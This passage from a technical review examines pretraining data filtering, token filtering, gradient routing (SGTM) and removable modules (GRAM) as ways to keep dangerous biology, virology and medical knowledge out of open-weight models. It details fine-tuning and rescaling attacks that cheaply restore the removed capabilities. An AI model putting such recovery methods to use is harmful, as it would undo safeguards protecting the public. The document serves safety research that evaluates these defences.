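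A more serious problem is that the team never tried to make the unfiltered model learn faster. By their own argument, a fair comparison would use the fastest-learning version of each model that an attacker could easily reach. They compared a filtered model rescaled to learn faster with the unfiltered model as released, and the unfiltered model still did better on held-out questions. Rescaling might help the unfiltered model too, which would widen the gap again. Training both models on an unrelated subject would also be useful. If the filtered model were slow to learn that too, the arrangement of its weights would be a more likely explanation than the missing biology.

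The slowed unfiltered model is also weak evidence that rescaling can protect a model as filtering does. Rescaling doesn't change the model's answers, so at release it still contains the same knowledge as the ordinary unfiltered model, and an attacker doesn't need to fine-tune it. O'Brien and colleagues measured the ordinary model's accuracy on the full benchmark at 52.8%. After the attack, the slowed version scored 42.7% on the held-out questions, which suggests that the attack damaged existing knowledge. Rescaling that shrinks the steps for some weights enlarges them for others, and the larger steps may have caused the damage.

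The re-test also did not repeat the attack behind the original claim. O'Brien and colleagues used a far longer run on scientific papers, while the re-test used fewer than 1,200 short questions. They also compared filtering with circuit breaking, which the re-test left out. The re-test therefore does not overturn their finding that filtering outlasts post-hoc methods, but nobody knows how much of the advantage would remain if an attacker rescaled every model first.

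The re-test does show that an attacker can get higher accuracy from a filtered model with little extra effort. Rescaling raised held-out accuracy by 8.7 points, to 54.0%, with no additional training or data. That is slightly above the unfiltered model's 52.8% before any attack, so on this test the filtered model may have recovered fully after about 1,200 questions. However, the two scores come from different sets of questions, and some of the gain probably reflects test-taking skill. Still, estimates of the effort needed for recovery could be far too high if they are based on a single attack without rescaling. O'Brien and colleagues had warned that other attacks would probably work better than theirs.

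### Responses and later evidence

No one who wrote Deep Ignorance appears to have replied publicly to the re-test. O'Brien (2026), one of the two lead authors, reconsidered the project that autumn in a post on the forum LessWrong, without mentioning Rosati and colleagues. He wrote that filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe, and he worried that the paper had given "a too rosy picture".

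He also no longer accepts the paper's argument that a model adds little for someone with a search tool. He now thinks he was judging future models by the chatbots of the time, since AI agents help him a great deal even with programming, which he already knows how to do. On this view, a model that lacks the facts but can reason well about documents is still dangerous.

The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion about biological models in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (October 2026). The institute describes filtering as one of the most promising safeguards for open weights because it often takes much more computing power to undo than post-training methods do. But it found that the protection does not necessarily survive fine-tuning.

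The underlying study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The models had between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. Filtering made them worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins, especially those from viruses that infect humans, but largely preserved their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on sequences from the missing viral families restored the lost ability. This cost more for larger models, but even the largest needed only about $80 of computing time. The missing information did have to be put back, but an attacker who had the sequences could do that cheaply.

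## Filtering single tokens, and what happens with scale

The Deep Ignorance filter keeps or deletes whole documents, so it discards a lot of harmless text along with the dangerous parts. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They removed medicine, as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, and tried to keep biology. In their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering made the missing ability almost nine times as hard to restore as document filtering did. In a later experiment with a different set-up, the advantage was much smaller.

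### Why tokens can be a better unit

Medical content is spread thinly across the web. Rathi and Radford's classifier labeled at least one token as medical in about 77% of the documents in their training data. Their document filter flagged 18% of documents, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. A document filter therefore deletes a lot of non-medical text and still leaves medical sentences in documents that are mostly about something else.

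Those leftover sentences can matter. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents. To compare the two units, they trained models with 521 million parameters while filtering between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For any given medical loss, the token-filtered models had a lower loss on biology.

They tried two ways of filtering a token. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens as context but never trains to predict them. In removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical token in the text, so the model never sees the original. Both use the loss

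$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i \in R} \ln p(x_i \mid \tilde{x}_{<i})$$

where $R$ is the set of non-medical positions and $\tilde{x}_{<i}$ is the text before position $i$. With masking, $\tilde{x}_{<i}$ is the original text. With removal, it has placeholders where the medical tokens were.

Suppose the text is "the doctor prescribed amoxicillin for ten days". Under masking, the model still reads "amoxicillin" before predicting "for ten days", so it can form a representation of the drug's name if that helps predict the words that follow. Removing the token prevents this but leaves a gap in the text.

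### Labelling the tokens cheaply

Token filtering needs a label for every token in the training data, and nobody has a large set of hand-labelled tokens. Rathi and Radford got their labels from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. Many of these features correspond to recognisable subjects.

The team used a published autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B, with about 16,000 features. Claude models described each feature and judged whether it was medical. After the team discarded the poorly described features, 600 medical ones remained. A token counts as medical if at least two of these features are four or more standard deviations above their average. The label then spreads to neighbouring tokens that activate any medical feature, so it covers all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

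Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the whole training set would take too much compute, so the team used the labels on 8.2 million tokens to train a linear classifier on the outputs of two small language models. One reads the text forwards and the other backwards, because the words on both sides of "virus" help show whether it refers to a disease or a computer program.

The best version had an F1 score of 0.894 on web text. F1 combines the share of medical tokens caught with the share of flagged tokens that are medical. Even a pair of 61-million-parameter models scored 0.880, while ModernBERT-Large, the 395-million-parameter model behind the Deep Ignorance classifier, scored 0.812.

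### Effective compute slowdown

Raw losses are hard to compare between models of different sizes, so Rathi and Radford convert them into training compute. They fit a curve to the medical losses of their unfiltered models and use it to find $C_b$, the compute at which an unfiltered model would match a filtered model's loss. If the filtered model took $C_f$ to train, the effective compute slowdown is $C_f / C_b$. A slowdown of 100 means that an unfiltered model could reach the same medical loss with 1% of the compute.

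At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering. Each model's training data was suited to its size, so compute grows roughly with the square of the parameter count. On that basis, the token-filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters, and the document-filtered model about as well as one with 330 million.

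The smallest unfiltered model in the series has 61 million parameters, so the figure of 7,000 appears to be extrapolated beyond the models the curve is based on. The exact figure is less certain than the trend.

The slowdown grows with scale because filtered models improve more slowly at medicine as compute increases. Suppose the unfiltered loss falls as $C^{-\alpha}$ and the filtered loss as $C^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ smaller than $\alpha$. Setting the two equal gives $C_b = C_f^{\beta/\alpha}$, up to a constant factor, so the slowdown is proportional to

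$$C_f^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}$$

If $\beta$ were half of $\alpha$, a hundred times more compute would make the slowdown ten times larger.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same widening gap with document filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Their filtered models trained on general text and virology but not on cybersecurity, nuclear physics or the programming language Lisp. They suggest that small models improve on any subject mainly by learning general features of language, which they can learn from other text, while more of what large models learn is specific to the subject and is lost through filtering. This is a plausible guess. They trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

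After further training on multiple-choice questions, Rathi and Radford's largest filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no visible effect on scores in other subjects.

The methods differed more in free-form answers. When asked how adults get botulism, a document-filtered model wrongly mentioned *Salmonella* and fungal toxins but correctly connected the illness with food. The model trained with loss masking attributed the illness to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

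In models of up to 521 million parameters, loss masking was about ten times less effective when filtering began only after the first 40% of training.

### The fine-tuning attack

The slowdown describes what a model failed to learn in pretraining. It does not measure how much training an attacker would need to recover the capability, because an attacker can use concentrated medical text instead of general web pages. Rathi and Radford therefore fine-tuned each model on PubMed articles until its medical loss matched the unfiltered baseline's.

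They compared filtering with RMU, which scrambles a finished model's activations on the unwanted subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens to recover as the RMU model, the one with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the one with token removal needed 13 times as many. The RMU model's loss started about three times as high as the token-removal model's, but most of the difference disappeared within a few steps.

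Masking and removal gave different results even though neither model was trained to predict medical tokens. The masked model could still read those tokens, and the representations it formed may have given the attacker a head start. Rathi and Radford raise this as a possible weakness of masking, but they did not examine the representations to see whether it explains the difference.

RMU, a weak baseline, was the only unlearning method in the comparison. Glarou and Jaggi later ran token removal, document filtering and RMU on the same subject, with these average numbers of PubMed tokens to recovery:

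| Parameters | Document filtering | Token removal | Document filtering + RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million |

In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, token removal was at most 2.2 times as hard to undo as document filtering. Rathi and Radford found a ratio of nearly nine with a larger model. Part of the difference may come from the document filter. Glarou and Jaggi set theirs to catch 99% of medical documents, which meant deleting many harmless ones, whereas Rathi and Radford chose a balance between missing medical documents and deleting harmless ones. Glarou and Jaggi also used their own classifiers and a different optimiser for both pretraining and the attack. Nobody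 has measured these effects separately.

All the numbers in the table are very small. Each attack step used about 41,000 tokens, so the largest token-filtered model recovered in about six steps and the largest document-filtered model in two or three.

But a model can match the baseline's loss on PubMed articles without having relearned medicine. Glarou and Jaggi also measured the loss on correct answers to medical questions at the point where the models matched the baseline on PubMed. In the 521-million-parameter models, the attack had by then removed most of the damage that RMU did to the answers, reducing the gap to the baseline's loss from 5.35 to 1.63. It had removed hardly any of the damage from filtering: the gap went from 2.64 to 2.34 after token removal and from 1.37 to 1.54 after document filtering. A model can probably improve a lot on PubMed by learning how medical papers are written,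 so text loss may badly understate the work needed to restore usable knowledge.

### Does recovery get harder as models grow?

Rathi and Radford measure how hard each method is to undo by the compute used for the attack as a share of the compute used for pretraining. By this measure, every method they tested, including filtering, becomes easier to undo as models grow. The share falls fastest for RMU, so filtering's advantage over RMU widens.

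In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the number of tokens needed to undo token removal rose from 0.16 million for the smallest model to 0.23 million for the largest. Pretraining data grew about ninefold between those models, so the tokens needed fell as a share of pretraining tokens, from about 0.007% to 0.001%. Some of the rise in the count may be due to a stricter filter, since Glarou and Jaggi hid 20% of tokens in the largest model and 15% in the others. For document filtering, both the count and the share fell.

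Roland and colleagues gave the attacker the same budget at every model size, about half a million tokens from each missing subject. Larger filtered models resisted the attack better, as measured by how far behind an unfiltered model of the same size they were afterward. The fixed budget partly explains this result. Larger unfiltered models have seen more of the subject, so the same amount of text restores a smaller part of what is missing.

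When suitable text is hard to find, the number of tokens an attacker needs matters more than the share of pretraining compute. The share better indicates whether someone who could not afford to train a model could afford to restore the removed capability. Filtered models do poorly on that measure at every size.

RMU's steep decline may also come from how it was tuned. Rathi and Radford used the same two RMU constants for every model. Glarou and Jaggi point out that a constant's effect depends on the size of a model's activations, so they adjusted it for each model. At every size, their RMU models needed 1.3 to 1.5 times as many tokens as models with document filtering alone, with no sign of a collapse. However, they applied RMU to models that had already been through document filtering, so the attacker still had to teach the missing medical knowledge after undoing the RMU. A series of well-tuned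 RMU runs on unfiltered models would settle the question.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A model that knows nothing about a subject might be harder to control when a user asks about it. Earlier work on toxic language found that models trained on less of it were worse at recognising it, and so harder to teach to respond well. Rathi and Radford expected a similar problem with medicine.

They fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse common health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both. The token-removal model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered baseline, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The loss-masked model refused health questions slightly less often than the baseline. The document-filtered model generalised badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

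Rathi and Radford's explanation is that the model only has to distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. But toxic language mostly uses ordinary words in a hostile way, so a model has to understand the context to recognise it.

This fits the differences between the methods fairly well. Only removal makes medical words new to the model. Masking leaves them in the context, and document filtering leaves them in every document that the classifier lets through.

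They also tested whether 61-million-parameter models could distinguish neurology from infectious disease. The token-filtered models were much worse at this than the baseline, although they could still separate medicine from everything else. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse medical questions in general, but would struggle to make it treat one branch of medicine differently from another.

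Someone with the weights can train these refusals away, so they are mainly useful against people who can only send prompts.

### When the labels are wrong

Rathi and Radford tested how much labelling errors matter by randomly flipping some of their classifier's labels before filtering. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, but further increases did progressively less additional harm. Their best classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens, so better labels might improve on the results above. Random flips are only a rough model of real mistakes, because a real classifier is more likely to miss the same kind of passage repeatedly, which could leave one part of the subject almost intact.

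A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by filtering more aggressively. This removes nearly all the medical text along with a lot of harmless text, but a large enough model can still learn the wanted subjects from what is left. In models of up to 521 million parameters, the balance between medical and general loss under aggressive filtering improved with size, but the filtering made every model somewhat worse at everything.

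Token classifiers also work well when their training labels are crude. One trained on labels for whole documents or sentences was only slightly worse than one trained on token labels. Rathi and Radford also used a weak classifier to label the training data for a stronger one. The stronger token classifier did better than the weak classifier that labeled its data, but the stronger document classifier did worse than the one that labeled its data.

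All of these classifiers learned from labels produced by models far more capable than the models whose training data they filtered. Developers of the most advanced models have no stronger model to label their data. Rathi and Radford also warn that sufficiently capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, which would reverse the favourable trend they found at small scale.

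Missing labels are a more ordinary problem. Roland and colleagues labelled only half the training data for a set of 800-million-parameter models and treated the rest as harmless. The filtered models did as well on the subjects targeted for removal as the unfiltered baseline did 85% of the way through its training.

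## Routing a subject into separate parameters and deleting them

Filtering works less well when labels are missing, because every document the classifier overlooks trains the whole network. Gradient routing is meant to limit this by confining the unwanted subject to a small reserved part of the network, which the developer deletes after training. In experiments with small models, most of what the network learned from unlabelled documents on the same subject also ended up in the reserved part. With poor labels, routing therefore removes a subject more thoroughly than filtering does. But when researchers used fine-tuning to recover the subject from the most developed version, they needed about as much of it as they did for a filtered model.

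### Choosing which weights a document can change

Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced the method in October 2024, in *Gradient Routing*. Ordinary training computes the gradient by working backwards from the loss and passing an error signal along every connection in the network. Gradient routing multiplies that signal by a number that the developer chooses for each connection and each piece of text. If a node $v$ feeds into nodes $u$, the routed derivative of the loss $L$ is

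$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{vu}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

Setting every $\alpha_{vu}$ to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting one to 0 blocks the gradient along that connection. Only the backward pass changes, so the whole network still helps predict every document.

The first demonstration used images of handwritten digits. The team trained a network to compress each image into a code of 32 numbers, and routed the digits 0–4 to one half of the code and 5–9 to the other. A decoder that saw only the second half could reconstruct 5–9 well (an average error of 0.08) but not 0–4 (0.32). This worked only with a penalty that kept most of the code close to zero. Without the penalty or any routing, a network trained on 5–9 alone produced codes from which a decoder could reconstruct 0–4 just as well, with an error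 of 0.08. The network had apparently learned general features, such as strokes and curves, that were enough to reconstruct the other digits, so representations can still be useful for a subject that was left out of the training data.

In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed a single token, "California", to one of the numbers in the activations of 13 layers. The other tokens most closely associated with that number included "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed. Changing the number by a fixed amount made the model write about California and other states. Labelling one token had therefore captured a broader topic, which helps when labels are incomplete but also means that the reserved part can take in neighbouring subjects the developer wants to keep.

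### Expand, Route, Ablate

The main unlearning experiment used a 28-million-parameter model and 400,000 simple children's stories. The forget set was every story containing "tree", "forest", "woodland" or their plurals, about a fifth of the total. The procedure has three steps:

1. Expand. Add 64 new neurons to each of the first five layers.
2. Route. Train the model from scratch on all the stories. On tokens in forget stories, multiply the updates to the original neurons in those layers by a factor that depends on how typical the token is of the forget set. The factor is 1 for "the", about 0.27 for "bird" and −0.75 for "tree". The negative factor pushes the original neurons away from predicting the word.
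3. Ablate. Delete the new neurons, then repair the model with a few steps of training on 64 retain stories.

Cloud and colleagues compared this with filtering, RMU and an earlier design called DEMix, which gives each subject its own block of neurons and switches off the other blocks when the model reads about that subject. They hid the labels on some of the forget stories, so each method treated those stories as harmless. Then they fine-tuned each model on 64 forget stories and recorded the lowest forget loss it reached.

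When all the labels were available, filtering held up best against fine-tuning. Routing did no better than RMU after the team accounted for the general damage routing had caused, although applying RMU after routing worked better than either alone. When some labels were missing, routing outperformed every other method, including filtering, both before and after fine-tuning. Deleting the same extra neurons from a control model trained without routing hardly changed it, so the routing was responsible for the effect of the deletion.

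The method substantially worsened the model's performance on what it was meant to retain, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed. In one sample story, the characters "found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy". The model seems to have lost the noun without learning to avoid sentences that need it.

The team also tried routing on a 0.7-billion-parameter model. They routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on papers from the WMDP-Bio forget set by 1.69, but raised the loss on ordinary web text even more, by 1.94. The team then repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text and tried to restore the removed knowledge with 20 steps of training on two samples from the forget set. The loss was still 0.18 above its original level on the biology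 papers, compared with 0.03 on web text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation barely changed the 0.18 figure, so the routing affected more than those words.

The deletion was not selective, so the evidence for a lasting loss of virology depends on the difference that remained after the repair. Deleting the same number of neurons from an ordinary model and repairing it in the same way would show how much of that difference came from routing. Both attacks were too small to show how hard virology is to recover.

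### Absorption

The argument for routing over filtering the data with the same labels is that routing also deals with some of the unlabelled text on the subject. Cloud and colleagues propose a mechanism for this called absorption. Routing the labelled text builds features for the subject in the reserved neurons. Those neurons are also active when the network reads unlabelled text on the subject, and they help to predict it. This leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct, so it learns less about the subject.

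An invented model with two weights predicts $f + r$, where $f$ is the reserved weight. The right answer on forget text is 1, the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(f + r - 1)^2$, and the step size is 0.5. Labelled examples update only $f$, and unlabelled examples update both weights. If both weights start at zero, three labelled examples bring $f$ to 0.875. An unlabelled example then raises each weight by 0.0625, which brings the prediction to 1, so further examples change nothing. Deleting $f$ leaves a prediction of 0.0625. If the unlabelled example comes first, it raises both weights to 0.5, and deleting $f$ leaves a prediction of 0.5. A filtered model has no reserved weight, so $r$ converges to 1 with repeated unlabelled examples.

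In this toy model, absorption works only once the reserved weight has learned something. If real networks behave the same way, most of the leakage into the other weights should happen early in training.

The DEMix result fits this account. Deleting the forget block in DEMix removed the subject only when every forget story had a label. DEMix processes an unlabeled forget story with the retain block alone, so the retain block has to learn about trees itself. DEMix also differs from routing in other ways, so the comparison supports absorption but doesn't show that absorption alone explains the difference.

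### Selective Gradient Masking

In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues, including Cloud, published a revised method called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). It reserves part of every layer instead of adding neurons to some layers. Each layer of a standard language model has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a larger number of neurons, which then process the result at each position. In their largest model, SGTM reserved one of the 32 heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each of the 16 layers, or about 4.2 million weights (1.7% of the model's total).

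Write $\theta_f$ for the reserved weights and $\theta_r$ for all the others. The treatment of each document depends on its label:

| Label | Weights used for the prediction | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Forget | $\theta_f$ and $\theta_r$ | $\theta_f$ only |
| Unlabelled | $\theta_f$ and $\theta_r$ | $\theta_f$ and $\theta_r$ |
| Retain | $\theta_r$, with $\theta_f$ set to zero | $\theta_r$ only |

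For forget text, the training algorithm computes the full gradient, then sets the $\theta_r$ part to zero before the update. For retain text, it sets $\theta_f$ to zero during the prediction, so those weights don't affect the prediction or receive an update. Only a small share of the harmless text needs a retain label (10% in the largest experiment). The rest goes into the unlabelled group and is trained on as usual. After training, the developer sets $\theta_f$ to zero permanently and releases the model.

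The 2024 version blocked the error signal at the neurons' activations, so the signal could not travel through those neurons to earlier layers. This distorted the updates there, even for weights that were supposed to learn from the text. The matrix that multiplies the neurons' outputs comes after the blocked point, so forget text also continued to update it. SGTM lets the signal travel normally, then erases only the gradients of the protected weights. In the Wikipedia experiment described below, the older version trained so inefficiently that its final losses roughly matched those of a filtered model after 20% of its training.

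Part of SGTM's training switches off the reserved weights and requires the rest of the network to predict retain text alone, which should also make the rest of the network less dependent on those weights. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) tested a strict version of routing in which repeated stories could update only one group of neurons and all other stories only the remaining neurons. Even before any deletion, the model was worse at new stories than an ordinary one. Deleting the first group then did more harm the longer the model had trained. The paper's explanation is that the two groups adapt to each other. Although each learns from different text, both are active in every prediction, so the remaining neurons come to rely on the first group's output.

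### Gradient norms and leakage

To test SGTM with labels they could control, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They put some of the Spanish in the unlabelled data.

With 1% of the Spanish hidden, the SGTM model's final Spanish loss almost matched that of a model that had never seen Spanish. Filtering left a lower Spanish loss, meaning it removed less of the language. However, the SGTM model learned English more slowly, and its final English loss was about the same as the filtered model's after 80% of training. In further runs with different error rates, SGTM's advantage in forgetting was particularly large when the simulated classifier caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish. When the classifier caught all of it, filtering removed the language just as well.

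They looked for absorption by measuring how strongly each kind of text would change each group of weights $\theta$. They used the relative gradient norm, $\lVert \nabla_\theta L \rVert / \lVert \theta \rVert$, to adjust for the groups' different sizes. They gave new stories in both languages to an SGTM model trained with perfect labels, without applying any masks. Spanish text produced larger relative gradients in the reserved weights than in the others, and English text did the opposite. The reserved weights also received much larger updates from Spanish than from English.

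Absorption predicts this, but the evidence from the remaining weights is weaker. They received updates of similar size from both languages, with those from English only slightly larger. Judging by size alone, those weights should still learn a lot from unlabelled Spanish. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates also matters, but they did not measure direction.

Their leakage measure deals with the outcome directly. They trained ordinary models on all the English text plus increasing amounts of Spanish, which gave them a curve relating the number of Spanish tokens to the Spanish loss. For any SGTM model, they could then look up how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. Leakage is that number as a share of the undetected Spanish tokens:

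$$\text{leakage} = \frac{N_{\text{equivalent}}}{N_{\text{undetected}}}$$

In one run, 20% of the Spanish training data, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After the deletion, the model's Spanish loss equalled that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.7%. Filtering has 100% leakage by definition, because any document the filter misses has its full effect on the model.

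The 64-million-parameter model's leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was undetected. The team also tested models with 8, 18 and 34 million parameters. Larger models leaked less at every level of undetected Spanish.

The lower leakage rate in larger models is encouraging, but it doesn't necessarily mean that less Spanish leaked in total. The larger models also trained on more text, and the largest took about eight times as many training steps as the smallest. Its leakage rate would have to be less than an eighth of the smallest model's for the total to be lower.

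The measurement may also understate leakage. Deleting part of a network can leave the model giving unreasonably low probabilities to some tokens, which raises the loss without removing any knowledge. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other comparisons by training one adjustment per token, but they left the correction out of the leakage measurements to simplify the comparison between sizes. A relearning attack on these models would be a stricter test. Spanish is also easy to tell apart from English, so the reserved weights had a clear signal.

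### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The more realistic test used a 254-million-parameter model and 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Shilov and colleagues labeled each article with the single topic that Wikipedia's classifier scored highest. Biology articles, which contained 3.7% of the tokens, were the forget set. The labels were imperfect even without added errors, because articles on medicine or the environment also contain plenty of biology.

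They compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter deleted only biology articles. The strict filter also deleted articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. Both filtered models trained for as many steps as the baseline, with other articles replacing the deleted ones.

The table shows the final losses as compute penalties. A penalty of 95% means the unfiltered baseline could have reached the same loss with 5% of its training compute. A negative penalty means the model reached a lower loss than the baseline.

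| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

SGTM removed the most biology and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. Its loss on biology was higher than either filter's at any given loss on the subjects to be kept. The results were similar when the team targeted military history and warfare instead of biology.

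Shilov and colleagues report the penalty to general knowledge as 5% in one place and 6% in another. That figure compares SGTM with the unfiltered baseline, but a developer worried about biology would choose between SGTM and a filter. Filtering frees training time for other subjects, so by the table's figures, SGTM's result on general topics is equivalent to using about 14% less compute than the weak filter's and 17% less than the strict filter's.

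### How quickly biology comes back

Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned all the weights of each model on an even mixture of biology and other articles until its biology loss matched the baseline's. They also attacked a copy of the baseline after removing biology from it with RMU.

| Model | Fine-tuning steps to recovery | Forget tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
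| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM took seven times as many steps to undo as RMU. This is the paper's main result on robustness, but it provides little evidence about routing in particular, because the weak filter did nearly as well (325 steps, compared with 350 for SGTM) and RMU is a poor representative of post-hoc methods. The step counts are all multiples of 25, so the gap between SGTM and the weak filter may be no more than one interval between measurements.

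The totals are much larger than in other experiments. The training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so the attacker needed an amount of biology text comparable to what the baseline had learned from. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models recovered medicine after fewer than 250,000 tokens. Differences between the attacks could explain much of this gap, since Shilov and colleagues do not report searching for the best learning rate for each model.

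SGTM had slightly worse general knowledge than the filtered models, and a worse model might simply learn more slowly. To check this, the team compared SGTM with earlier checkpoints of the filtered models that had the same loss on general topics. These came from step 8,500 of 9,689 for the weak filter and step 8,000 for the strict filter. In this comparison, SGTM lost its advantage over the weak filter, and the two recovered in about the same number of steps. SGTM stayed ahead of the strict filter for the first 100 steps or so.

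During relearning, SGTM's biology loss fell faster than the weak filter's at first and then followed the same path. Shilov and colleagues take this to mean that the deletion removed most of the biology but hid some of it only superficially. They also see signs that the model's structure interferes with relearning. The evidence for that interference is thin, because a model that lacked the same information as the weakly filtered one, and had a little of its remaining biology suppressed, would produce the same curve.

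Another measurement makes SGTM look even more similar to filtering. The SGTM model already had a compute penalty of 85% on biology before the deletion, because only 1.7% of its weights were free to learn from biology articles. The deletion raised the penalty to 99%. The attack therefore tested a model that had never learned much biology.

Looser settings let the model learn more biology. In one version, the team reserved 256 neurons per layer and allowed biology articles to update the token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) and the matrices applied to the neurons' outputs. The penalty on biology was 30% before the deletion and 88% after it, compared with 95% for the weak filter. This version would suit a developer who wants to give trusted users the full model and everyone else the reduced one. It is also a better test of whether a well-learned subject stays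 removed after deletion, but the relearning results come only from the stricter version.

All these results rest on text loss. Shilov and colleagues also expect SGTM to share filtering's weakness to facts supplied in the prompt.

### Related designs

Ghosal and colleagues had found problems with strict routing, so they controlled which neurons are active instead of which ones receive gradients. They wanted to stop models from memorising repeated passages word for word without losing the general lessons in them. In each layer, 70% of the neurons are always on, and the rest form a pool of "memorization sinks". Each document's identification number switches on a fixed selection of the sinks, which was 30% of the sinks in the main experiments. Training on other text repeatedly erases part of a memorised passage from the always-on neurons, but it disturbs the sinks assigned to that passage less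 often, so the memory builds up in those sinks. After training, the developer deletes all the sinks.

In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, this closed at least half of the gap in loss between memorised and new stories. The models still predicted new stories about as well as ordinary models trained on the same repeated text. The method tolerated inconsistent identification numbers in up to 10% of cases but worked much less well at 50%. Ghosal and colleagues leave resistance to adversarial extraction for later work. On the Wikipedia task, Shilov and colleagues tested a variant of SGTM that closely resembles this design. It kept more general knowledge than standard SGTM but balanced forgetting and retaining less well than standard SGTM or even the two filters.

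Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, applied the idea to an already trained model. Their method removes the effects of corrupted training data, such as mislabeled images, when the developer has found only some of it. It adds new neurons to the network and uses NPO to suppress what the original neurons learned from the known bad examples. It then trains on all the data again, sending the known bad examples along one shared path through the new neurons and every other example along a random path. Undiscovered corruption tends to collect in the new neurons too, and the developer then discards those neurons.

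On image classifiers, the method restored the correct label for 81% of the corrupted images, averaged over three kinds of corruption and ten levels of discovery. Retraining from scratch without the known bad examples restored only 54%, because the undiscovered ones were still in the data. Accuracy on clean images was about 90% in both cases. This suggests that something like absorption can happen after training as well as during it, at least in small image models. But these scores don't measure how quickly the model would relearn what it lost after the deletion.

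Later work uses routing for other purposes. Roland and colleagues built models with several removable modules, and Wybitul and colleagues applied SGTM in only some training steps to vary how entangled two subjects became. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends routing to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The model has two adapters, one to keep and one to delete. When a detector flags an unintended behaviour, training updates only the second adapter, at double strength so that the total pressure to learn stays the same.

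## Removable modules for several subjects

SGTM gives a developer two versions of a model, one with the reserved weights and one without. A developer needs more versions if a vaccine laboratory should get virology knowledge, a security firm should get cybersecurity knowledge and everyone else should get neither. Roland and colleagues extended gradient routing to handle several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), gives each subject its own removable part of the network. Deleting a part left the model with about as little knowledge of that subject as a model trained on filtered data. Fine-tuning then restored slightly more of the knowledge than it did in filtered models, but much less than it did after post-hoc unlearning.

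### One training run for many versions

Each subject can be present or absent, so four subjects allow 16 versions of a model. With filtering, a developer needs a separate pretraining run for each version it offers, which is too expensive for the largest models.

Model branching takes less compute. The developer pretrains one model on general text alone, then fine-tunes a separate copy on each sensitive subject. If the fine-tuning trains only low-rank adapters, the provider can serve everyone from one base model and attach an adapter for customers with clearance.

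GRAM trains on everything in a single run. It keeps the block of neurons in each layer and adds a much smaller block for every sensitive subject. A subject's small blocks, taken across all layers, are its module. If $h$ is the input to the neurons in one layer, their output is

$$E_0(h) + \sum_{i} m_i\,E_i(h)$$

where $E_0$ is the main block, $E_i$ is the block for subject $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 when that module is on and 0 when it is off. In a model with 800 million parameters, each module had 49.2 million.

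The label on a batch of text determines which parts run and which learn. The proportions below apply to the experiments on real data.

| Text | Parts that make the prediction | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General | Shared weights, plus one random module in 20% of batches | The same parts |
| Virology | Shared weights and the virology module | The module always, the shared weights half the time |

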